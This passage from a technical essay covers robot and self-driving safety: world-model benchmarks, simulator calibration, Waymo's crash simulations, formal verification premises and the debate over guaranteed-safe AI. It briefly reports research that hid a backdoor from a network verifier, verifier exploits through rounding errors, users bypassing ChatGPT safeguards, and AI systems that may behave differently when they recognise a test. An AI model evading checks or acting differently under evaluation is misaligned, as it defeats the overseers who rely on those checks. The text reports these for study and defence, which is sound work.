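A world model learns from data, so nobody has to write rules for each kind of road user. But a driving log contains only one trajectory for each scene, the one the car drove. A model can therefore predict well by learning what usually happens in such a scene, without learning how the car's motion affects it.

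Bae and Kim (2026), in *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested this on models that predict which parts of the space around a car are occupied, and by what kind of object. The models divide the space into 0.4-metre cubes, up to 40 metres from the car in each direction. They take four past frames and a planned trajectory, and predict the next three seconds in half-second steps.

For each of 150 recorded scenes, Bae and Kim created nine alternative trajectories by changing the car's speed, the curvature of its path, or both. Each change starts at zero and grows smoothly over the three seconds. They sorted the 1,350 trajectories by how far each lay from the 30 most similar ones in the training data. For each scene, three of the nine trajectories are common, three are rare, and three lie beyond 99 per cent of the training trajectories.

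Nobody recorded what the car would have seen on these alternative paths, so Bae and Kim compute where everything in the recorded future would lie relative to a car on each path. If the car had turned 10 degrees to the left, for example, a building straight ahead would appear 10 degrees to the right. The score measures how well the prediction overlaps with this computed scene. For each kind of object, it divides the number of boxes that both assign to that kind by the number that at least one of them does. The table shows the average over all kinds of object, as a percentage. The first column uses more recordings and fewer time steps than the others, so only scores within a column are directly comparable.

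| Method | Recorded trajectory | Common alternatives | Rare alternatives | Extreme alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 27.1 | 23.2 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| COME | 34.2 | 31.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| I²-World | 39.7 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 23.1 |
| ReCast, Bae and Kim's model | 37.4 | 37.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Last observed scene, shifted to fit the trajectory | 33.8 | 36.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

I²-World predicted the recorded trajectories best but did much worse than ReCast on the extreme ones. An engineer who chose a world model by its score on recorded data would therefore have picked the wrong one for testing unusual manoeuvres. When Bae and Kim deliberately gave the models the wrong trajectory, the scores of all the trained models dropped. So the models' predictions depend on the trajectory they are given, but they are not accurate enough when it is unusual.

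ReCast uses the planned motion to calculate where each part of the future scene appeared in the earlier frames, and takes information from there. This step alone raised its score on the alternative trajectories by 19 to 22 points.

The method in the last row of the table takes the last observed scene, assumes that nothing in it moves, and shifts it to fit the car's path. It uses no training or prediction, yet it beats every trained model on the rare and extreme trajectories. It scores zero on space that the car has not yet seen. ReCast does better there, but still scores only 6.9 on extreme trajectories.

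Bae and Kim acknowledge that the benchmark tests geometry but not reactions. Every other road user keeps its recorded motion. In the braking example, the computed scene would therefore show the recorded car driving into the robot, and a world model that correctly predicted the driver's braking would lose points for it.

### Robot trials in generated video

For a robot arm, the main uncertainty is usually how objects respond when the arm touches them. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's robot controllers in video generated by Veo, Google's video model, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The controller receives a generated camera image and chooses an action. Veo then generates what the cameras would show after that action, and the cycle repeats.

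One study simulated eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulations predicted which versions would do better, even in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. They also revealed unsafe behaviour without putting people or equipment at risk.

A correct ranking is enough to choose between controllers, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. If three controllers succeed in 60, 70 and 80 per cent of real trials and in 30, 45 and 50 per cent of simulated ones, the simulation ranks them correctly but underestimates all three success rates.

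Contact can cause large errors in predicting how an object would have responded, because a few millimetres may decide whether a grasp holds. If a video model shows a cup rising with a gripper that only brushed its rim, a failed grasp counts as a success. If the cup disappears when the arm passes in front of it, a success may count as a failure. Running more simulations does not remove these errors, because the same model repeats them.

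### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A small number of real trials can measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Suppose an engineer simulates a controller in 2,000 random scenes and it succeeds in 76 per cent of them. The engineer then draws another 100 scenes at random and runs each one both in the simulator and in reality:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 70 | 10 |
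| Simulated failure | 0 | 20 |

In these 100 scenes, the controller succeeds 80 per cent of the time in simulation and 70 per cent in reality, so the simulator overestimates success by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the controller is 76 − 10 = 66 per cent. This is lower than the 70 per cent from the real trials because the 100 scenes were slightly easier than average, which the engineer knows only from the 2,000 simulations.

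With s for a simulated result and y for a real one, each 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate from N simulated scenes and n pairs is

$$\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i).$$

This is a simple case of what statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Like the doubly robust estimates used for old logs, it takes a model's average and adds a correction from real outcomes. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

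$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{y-s}^2}{n}},$$

where the two variances are those of the simulated results and of the differences within pairs. In the example, they are 0.18 and 0.09, which gives an interval of 66 ± 6 per cent. The 100 real trials alone would give 70 ± 9. To get an interval as narrow as the corrected one from real trials alone, the engineer would need about 210 of them.

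The improvement depends on how often the simulator is wrong about individual scenes, and a constant bias does no harm. If the simulator had instead wrongly predicted success in 14 scenes and failure in 4, it would still have been 10 points too optimistic on average, but the interval would have been ± 8 points, barely narrower than without simulation.

The paired scenes must again be a random sample, because a correction from easy scenes alone would be too small. The formula is also unreliable for small samples. If the simulator and reality agree in every one of 20 pairs, the second variance is zero and the interval is very narrow, although the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14 per cent. A new controller needs new pairs, just as it needs new calibration runs in conformal prediction.

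### Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes

Simulated crashes are harder to check against reality because nobody can restage a fatal crash with real people. Waymo, a robotaxi operator, has published some of the most detailed work on such simulations. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced human drivers with the company's software, the Waymo Driver.

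Waymo started with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and obtained enough material to reconstruct 91. An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs, witness statements and data recorders to work out how each vehicle had moved. The firm did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for. After Waymo excluded vehicles and roads that its software could not handle, 72 crashes remained.

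The study distinguishes the initiator of a crash, whose surprising action created the danger, from the responder, who had to react. In the simulations, the Waymo Driver avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the initiator, partly by definition, since the software does not run red lights or drive drunk. It avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82 per cent) when it replaced the responder.

The Waymo Driver approached each scene at its own speed, which often differed from that of the person it replaced, so it might have arrived several seconds earlier or later and never met the other vehicle. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two still approached the same point together. This makes the test harder, and the simulation shows how the software handles another driver making the same mistake in front of it, rather than what would have happened on the day of the crash.

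Many of the original drivers were impaired, so beating them is a low standard. The later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, adds a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real person drives like this all the time.

For each crash, an analyst marks when the first sign of danger appears and when the danger is clear. A formula fitted to recordings of real drivers converts the time between the two into a response time. The model then simulates braking, with deceleration rising over 0.28 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared. The researchers also simulated swerves to the left and right.

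The comparison between the Waymo Driver and the model covered the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo Driver had to brake or steer urgently and had a chance of avoiding the crash.

| | Waymo Driver | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference is two collisions in one Arizona city, too few to establish how much better the software is. A version for the engineering society SAE International, also by Scanlon and colleagues (2026), gives the same figures, so they probably still describe software from 2022.

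The comparison also leaves out everything that happens before the emergency. The NIEON model copies the Waymo Driver's speed and position up to that moment and differs only afterwards. Scanlon and colleagues say they did this to measure the reaction separately. But the published figures imply that the Waymo Driver avoided 20 of the 39 responder crashes through its earlier driving alone, without any urgent manoeuvre. More than half of the cases are therefore left out of the comparison with an attentive human.

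### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers or a driver hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road, past a stopped SUV and into the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car was going 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres per second) when she appeared. She reported minor injuries.

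Five days later, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car had braked to less than 6 miles per hour before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its software.

Waymo developed the model, chose its settings and ran the calculation. The post does not include the distance at which the girl became visible, the response time the model used or any video. Waymo said in a 2022 post that the two papers behind its method were peer-reviewed, but reviewers of a method do not check how a company later applies it to a particular crash.

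The published braking values make it possible to estimate how much the claim depends on the human driver's reaction time. If both the Waymo car and the human driver brake as Scanlon and colleagues describe and do not swerve, the car has to start braking 4.1 metres before the point of contact to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour. The human has to start 2.1 metres before it to hit the girl at 14. At 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres per second), a car covers the 2-metre difference in a quarter of a second. The human's impact speed would fall from 14 to 11.5 miles per hour if the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner than Waymo's claim implies, and rise to 15.8 if the human reacted a tenth of a second later.

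The response time, which Waymo chooses, therefore matters a great deal. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company adjusts the response time to make its benchmark more or less strict, much like choosing a faster or slower group of drivers. Waymo's post does not specify which response time produced the 14 miles per hour.

The approach speed matters even more. If the human driver in Waymo's scenario takes an ordinary one second from first seeing the girl to braking, she would have become visible when the car was 9.7 metres away. At 14 miles per hour instead of 17, the same driver would have stopped about 30 centimetres short of her, a better result than the Waymo car's. This calculation treats her as standing at the point of contact, and a different response time would change the result somewhat.

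This supports the main objection to Waymo's claim. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Koopman argues that the right comparison is with a careful driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that drivers should expect children to step out between cars during school drop-off. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should share its video.

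Waymo's claim may be correct for a driver already passing the school at 17 miles per hour, but an attentive driver might have been going slower. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, it noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concludes that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. It would have been speeding if it was already travelling at 17 miles per hour about two seconds before the impact, but the NTSB's preliminary report does not give its speed inside the 15-mile-per-hour zone.

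To simulate how a careful driver would have fared, researchers would have to start before the girl appeared, when the car turned into the street beside the queue. They would also need to model how people choose their speed near a school. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON, based on the work of Schumann and colleagues, and said it can also represent drivers who anticipate risks. The company released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can run the model. But the three situations in which Schumann and colleagues compared it with human drivers all involve a sudden conflict between two vehicles, and none includes a pedestrian.

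## From a proof about a model to a claim about a robot

Waymo's figure for a human driver rests on assumptions about that driver, and safety proofs rest on assumptions too. The proof that the reversing cart never comes closer than 0.8 metres to the wall concerns an equation. To conclude that a real cart will not hit a real wall, an engineer needs five premises that the proof does not supply:

- The model contains every behaviour of the real system.
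- The robot's estimate of its own state and surroundings is within the assumed error.
- The robot starts in the assumed conditions and stays in them.
- The specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
- The software on the robot is the software that passed the check.

If each of the five premises holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, all five hold together with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whether or not they are independent. If one premise has only a 50 per cent chance of holding, we can be at most 50 per cent confident that the argument applies to the robot, even if the proof is flawless.

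### How small model errors grow

A model must allow everything the real system can do, but it does not have to be exact. The cart's disturbance w can stand for a slope, a worn tyre and an error in the equation, as long as their combined effect stays within 0.1 metres in each second.

Suppose that an engineer instead has a simulator that predicts a single run, and that each step of the prediction is wrong by at most ε. Suppose also that the real closed loop turns a difference between two states into at most L times that difference one step later. The gap e between prediction and reality then obeys

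$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

For an error of 1 centimetre per step, the bound depends almost entirely on L:

| Effect of one step on differences | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them, L = 0.9 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Preserves them, L = 1 | 50 cm | 1 m |
| Stretches them, L = 1.1 | 11.6 m | 1.4 km |

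The real gap may be much smaller, because errors in different directions partly cancel. But a bound of 11.6 metres is useless for a robot in a room, even though each prediction was accurate to within a centimetre.

L depends on both the robot and its controller. For the reversing cart, the existing error halves at each step, so adding an error of 10 centimetres per step never produces a total of more than 20 centimetres. For the simplified walking robot from the section on backup plans, at a height of 1 metre, a small position error can grow between footsteps by a factor of about 1.37 every tenth of a second, or nearly fivefold in half a second, and the next footstep has to correct it.

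When a robot touches things, there may be no finite L. If a gripper closes a millimetre too far to the left, the cup may stay on the table instead of rising with the hand. A model can still include both outcomes by leaving the result of a borderline grasp open. The proof must then cover each outcome, and every further contact multiplies the number of cases.

Some model errors are easier to describe by a probability than by a size. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that is wrong with a probability of at most p in each step. If a proof covers n steps of the model, the real system is safe with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and 50 steps, this bound is 95 per cent. A robot that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 in an hour, which makes the bound practically zero. For the bound to be 99 per cent over the hour, p would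 have to be below about one in 3.6 million. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) warns similarly that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

These bounds don't cover anything the model has no variable for. The cart's equation describes only its distance from the wall, so no limit on w accounts for the cart tipping over. Once somebody thinks of tipping, the engineer can add it to the model, but no calculation shows that the model includes everything that could go wrong.

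### Conformance testing

In conformance testing, the engineer records runs of the real robot and checks them for behaviour that the model does not allow. As in the counterfactual analysis, every second of the cart's log yields one value of w. If all the values lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the record conforms to the model. A single value of −0.13 refutes the model, even if the cart was far from the wall at the time.

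The engineer can then widen the bound and repeat the proof. If w can be as large as W in either direction, the reversing cart's guaranteed distance from the wall is 1 − 2W metres. For W = 0.13 it is 0.74 metres, and for W = 0.5 it is zero. A wider bound makes the model more likely to cover the real cart's behaviour, but it weakens the guarantee.

With more complicated robots, the comparison usually covers several seconds. A program uses the measured starting state and the recorded commands to compute the set of states that the model allows at each later moment. The measured states must all lie inside these sets. Another version simulates each recorded run and measures the largest distance between the simulation and the record. If that distance never exceeded 20 centimetres in any possible run, every simulated run with a safety margin of more than 20 centimetres would correspond to a safe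 real run, by the tube argument of Fainekos and Pappas.

Conformance tests can refute a model but cannot prove that it contains every behaviour of the robot. Three hundred random runs without a mismatch give the same 1 per cent bound as 300 runs without a collision, but a conformance test is often more informative. If the model has too little friction, for example, the mismatch may show up in every run, including harmless ones, long before the error causes a collision.

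If sensor error can make each logged distance wrong by 1 centimetre, each inferred w can be wrong by 2. An inferred value of −0.11 is then not enough to show a violation, and a value of −0.09 may still be one.

### When the controller acts

Timing is also part of the model. A robot's computer reads the sensors, calculates a command and holds it until the next reading. The reversing cart does this once a second. With the same network, it would move differently at other update rates. If it adjusted its speed continuously, it would approach the 1-metre mark and, without a disturbance, never pass it. If it started at 3 metres and updated its speed only every three seconds, it would drive at 1 metre per second for three seconds and hit the wall.

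A benchmark from a yearly competition for verification tools shows the same effect with a real neural network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a pendulum that a motor must bring towards upright. It starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity of up to 0.2 radians per second. From half a second to one second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The network updates the motor's torque every 0.05 seconds.

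Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that the pendulum always meets this requirement. A fourth, immrax, handles only controllers that react continuously. It found a violation in which the pendulum started from the largest angle and velocity and had not come within 1 radian after half a second.

Both results can be correct, because they concern different closed loops. The controller that reacts faster does worse, probably because the network pushes less as the pendulum gets closer to upright. A controller that holds its last command keeps up the stronger push for a few hundredths of a second longer, which may be just enough to meet the deadline.

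For a robot with an ordinary digital controller, the result for held commands is the relevant one if every update arrives on time, but a busy computer may send updates late. An engineer can allow for this by treating the time between updates as another disturbance, which might vary between 0.04 and 0.06 seconds, for example, and proving safety for every sequence of such intervals. The disagreement over the pendulum suggests that its margin is thin, so such a proof might well fail for it.

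### Errors in what the robot measures

So far the cart's measured distance from the wall has been exact. Suppose its sensor can be wrong by up to E metres. The network then commands a speed that is wrong by up to 0.5E, and the same calculation as before gives a guaranteed distance of 0.8 − E metres. With an error of up to 20 centimetres, the cart stays at least 60 centimetres from the wall.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to controllers that depend on cameras. It joins the sensor, the state estimator and the controller into one closed loop. The only remaining inputs are the physical disturbance and the estimation error, and both always take the values that are worst for safety. Because the controller is fixed, the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation does not optimise it. If the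 controller is too complicated to analyse exactly, a network verifier such as α,β-CROWN bounds its commands.

One of their cases is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple formula turns both estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centre line.

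Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. For error bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of these errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. For bounds that covered 99.7 per cent, the proof failed for this controller, although other settings of the steering formula remained safe.

The remaining 0.32 per cent is about one image in 310. If the aircraft used ten images a second and their errors were independent, all 200 images in a 20-second run would stay within the bounds only 53 per cent of the time. In reality, errors in successive images are probably related, because the same shadow appears in many of them. One large error also need not push the aircraft off the runway, since the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. But the 99.68 per cent describes simulated test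 images. It is not the probability that a real aircraft stays on the runway. (A conformal bound would give such a percentage a precise meaning, but only for new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs.)

Assuming the worst within the bounds still makes sense. In a second case, a rover steering around obstacles, Lin and colleagues compared their calculation with 10,000 random simulations from every point on a grid, and the simulations missed many of the unsafe states. Random errors tend to cancel over time, like the random pushes on the cart, but a poorly calibrated camera can be wrong in the same direction for minutes.

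A robot can also act to keep its errors within the bound. In the dark, the rover's position error may grow by 10 centimetres a second. Turning on its headlights resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated, for each state, how long the rover can safely drive without headlights, and used the result to decide when to turn them on.

A person the camera misses entirely is a harder problem, because there is no position estimate whose error could be bounded. A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they both miss one person in a million. If fog causes half of each sensor's misses and makes both miss the same people, they both miss about one person in 2,000. A robot can also treat any space it cannot see as possibly occupied, as in the RSS rule for limited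 views.

### Leaving the assumed conditions

A proof for starts between 2 and 3 metres does not cover a cart that starts at 0.3 metres. The robot can check its starting conditions when it is switched on, but it is harder to make sure that they last. Floors get wet, batteries age, and people change their habits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles once they get used to them, so even a million safe miles might not predict the safety of the next million.

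The usual answer is a runtime monitor, a program that checks whether the robot's observations are consistent with the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers struggled to model the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, and approximated it with three additional springs. The approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when real shots deviate from it and switch to a backup controller.

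A monitor tests conformance during operation, and it can only react to a violation that has already begun. If someone pushes the reversing cart 0.5 metres towards the wall while it is at 0.8 metres, it ends up at 0.4 metres. The monitor calculates that w was −0.5 and can make the cart back away and stop work. A push of 0.9 metres would take the cart into the wall before the monitor could measure it. Monitors therefore work best for conditions that deteriorate gradually, and for robots that keep more distance than the proof requires.

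### Harm that the specification leaves out

The cart's rule, G(d > 0), forbids it to touch the wall but allows it to run over a foot or block a fire exit. A robot arm that provably stops before it touches anyone may still drop a pan of hot oil. The proof is correct in each case, but the rule doesn't cover every harm the robot could cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, experts write rules by hand for limited properties that are easy to state formally, such as avoiding collisions. A level 7 specification would express everything people want in every context. The robot proofs in the previous sections are at about level 3.

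Engineers usually deal with this by choosing a stricter condition that is easy to measure. For example, if the arm must be still before a person can reach it, nobody has to define injury. But this condition also forbids harmless actions, such as handing someone a cup, so a useful household robot needs a more detailed rule, such as a limit on contact force. Each added detail is another chance to get the rule wrong. Outsiders can at least check an explicit rule for missing cases before the robot encounters them, which is hardly possible when what counts as safe is recorded only in a network's weights.

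Some notions of harm require a comparison with an alternative run. If a robot pulls a child out of the way of a car and bruises the child's arm, then under a limit on force only the bruise counts, even though the car would have done worse. A specification can include this comparison as a counterfactual query, but the answer then depends on a causal model that experiments may not be able to confirm.

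### Rounding errors and other differences in the software

Verifiers often treat a neural network as a function of real numbers, but the computer running it rounds almost every result. Many networks use a 32-bit number format with about seven significant digits. Between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432, this format can represent only even numbers.

Suppose the reversing cart's network calculates d − 1 by adding 16,777,216 to d, subtracting the same number again and then subtracting 1. In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, but at a distance of 1.01 metres the computer rounds the first sum to 16,777,218 and gets 1 instead of 0.01. The cart then drives at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.005. With the usual push towards the wall, it is 0.41 metres from the wall one second later, although the proof for exact arithmetic guarantees at least 0.8.

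Researchers have exploited this weakness in real verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a supposedly exact verifier's robustness proofs for image classifiers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks whose true behaviour differed radically from what a leading verifier calculated. They could also hide a backdoor in an existing network so that the verifier missed it. Tiny random changes to the weights disabled their attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

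Such networks are artificial, and ordinary rounding errors are small. A proof that leaves a gap of a millimetre will often tolerate them, but only a bound on the total rounding error can show that it does. The outward rounding that keeps reachable sets sound provides such a bound if the verifier applies it to the network's arithmetic as well as its own. JuliaReach, for instance, uses interval arithmetic for the pendulum's motion. Rounding can also produce false failures, so when CORA finds a failing run by simulation, it computes a reachable set around that run before reporting a violation.

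Even a sound calculation applies only to the network that was checked. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. For example, 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 is 0 or 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, depending on which operation comes first. A version of the network compressed for a cheaper chip is a different function and needs its own proof, as does every software update. A digital signature can confirm that the robot has loaded the right file, but not that hardware such as the brakes is connected.

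Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the gap with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain bugs could not make the landing software fail. According to Dickson, the result did not cover a defective transistor, let alone the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

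### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dickson criticizes a much more ambitious use of formal methods than checking a robot cart. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that powerful AI systems in general should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The design combines a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

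Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot provide enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conclusions from tests also depend on future inputs resembling the test inputs, which is doubtful for a system that changes its surroundings or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

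Dickson replies that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. He argues that a program would have to simulate a human body for years to predict what a new virus does to a person. In 2022, the most researchers could do was simulate a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. He also thinks we won't have complete data on the starting conditions for most serious threats. His main evidence is that no company sells a self-driving car with a proof that it will not crash, even though these companies have every reason to want one.

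In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving an AI safe in a world model only moves the difficulty to convincing others that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published defence of the approach, accepts that every guarantee is about a model. It proposes using models that over-approximate the system. For example, a model that puts an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature, and without exact data on how the system started. For the virus, a program would only have to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the defence accepts for the sake of caution.

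For robots that must not run into people, the defence is stronger than the objection. Thumm and Althoff's shield uses an upper limit on how fast people move and a measured position with a known error. It doesn't need to simulate a human body or predict where a person will go. Dickson is right that no car comes with an unconditional proof, but Pek and Althoff's test car did check its plans under stated assumptions while driving. His objection is stronger for a robot that looks after patients. Whether it gives someone the wrong pill depends on facts about medicine and about that person, which a limit on how fast people move doesn't help to establish.

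Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world could be modeled accurately. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could happen. A trained model might also predict well without anyone being able to check it. On their 0-to-5 scale for world models, Dalrymple and colleagues place trained black-box simulators at level 1, below causal models that experts have fully audited, at level 3.

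They also point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, because an engineer can measure, monitor and argue about an explicit assumption such as "nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second". But his objection still applies to explicit assumptions that are impossible to test.

Both sides have narrowed their disagreement somewhat. Dickson does not object to using formal models for rough failure estimates. According to the defence, the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids, but is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do. The last exception matters for robots in homes and streets, unless it is enough to assume rough limits on how people behave.

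The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has since moved away from physical systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple founded. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA planned to fund a second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems under quantitative guarantees, but cancelled it in favour of cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser.

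ARIA's stated reason is the speed of AI progress. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than open access, but companies have meanwhile released such systems openly. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also judges that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that let AI agents write and check proofs on a large scale.

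The change is therefore not evidence that physical modelling failed. But the programme will now produce fewer physical demonstrations that could have tested the critics' claim. Software is also easier to prove things about, because its own code can serve as most of the model. If AI agents make proofs easy to produce, more of the remaining risk will lie in the premises. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. The programme is funding tools to help them do so.

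## How large a system can be verified

Realistic premises help only if a computer can finish the proof. For the cart, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. For a robot with many moving parts, a long task and a camera, the calculation may run out of time or memory, or finish with bounds so loose that the verdict is "unknown".

### What makes a proof expensive

Checking a neural network exactly can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Take the puzzle "A or B is true, but not both". Let the inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and let a small network compute

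$$\min(1,\,a+b)+\min(1,\,2-a-b)-\min(a,\,1-a)-\min(b,\,1-b).$$

Each minimum takes a single ReLU neuron. For instance, min(a, 1 − a) equals a − ReLU(2a − 1). The first two terms represent the puzzle's two conditions and are at most 1 each. The last two terms lower the output whenever an input is neither true (1) nor false (0). The output therefore reaches 2 only at the puzzle's solutions, where one input is 1 and the other is 0.

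Larger puzzles of this type need one neuron per variable and one per condition. A program that could always decide quickly whether a network's output reaches a given value could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. Such puzzles are NP-complete, and every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is also NP-complete. Most trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case, and approximate bounds avoid the exponential time but leave some questions undecided.

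The number of state variables also limits what can be verified. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation with 50 grid points per variable needs 1.6 × 10¹⁰ points for six variables and 2.4 × 10²⁰ for twelve. At four bytes per point, the first grid needs about 62 gigabytes and the second about a billion terabytes. Random sampling has a similar problem. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) ran an older sampling tool on a rotating aircraft with six state variables. Memory limited them to 50 million samples, equivalent to a grid with only 19 points per variable, and the tool found hardly any of the states it was meant to find. Set propagation needs no grid, but splitting the sets makes their number grow in the same way.

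Long runs are hard to verify because each step adds approximation error. One task in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, involves a neural network controller that balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds. The controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 evaluations of the network. Only CORA completed the task, and only for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as required. Because there are four state variables, those ranges cover less than 3 per cent of the required set by volume.

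Contact multiplies the number of cases. If each of a robot hand's five fingertips can be off an object, stick to it or slide along it, there are 243 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. Over ten steps, these can form up to 7 × 10²³ sequences. Most never occur, but the program has to rule them out. None of the competition's 12 benchmarks includes making or breaking contact.

A camera also gives the controller far more inputs. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, whereas no controller in the competition has more than 12 inputs.

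### The 2026 competition

The competition's category for neural network controllers, now in its eighth year, had four entrants in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers ran them all on the same hardware. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues call these networks fairly simple and point out that tools can analyse larger ones in isolation. In a closed loop, the tool has to bound the network's output again at every step, over a set of states that the previous steps have enlarged.

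The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove the requirement, except where it lists another result. It covers some of the tasks and omits immrax, which treats every controller as if it reacted continuously.

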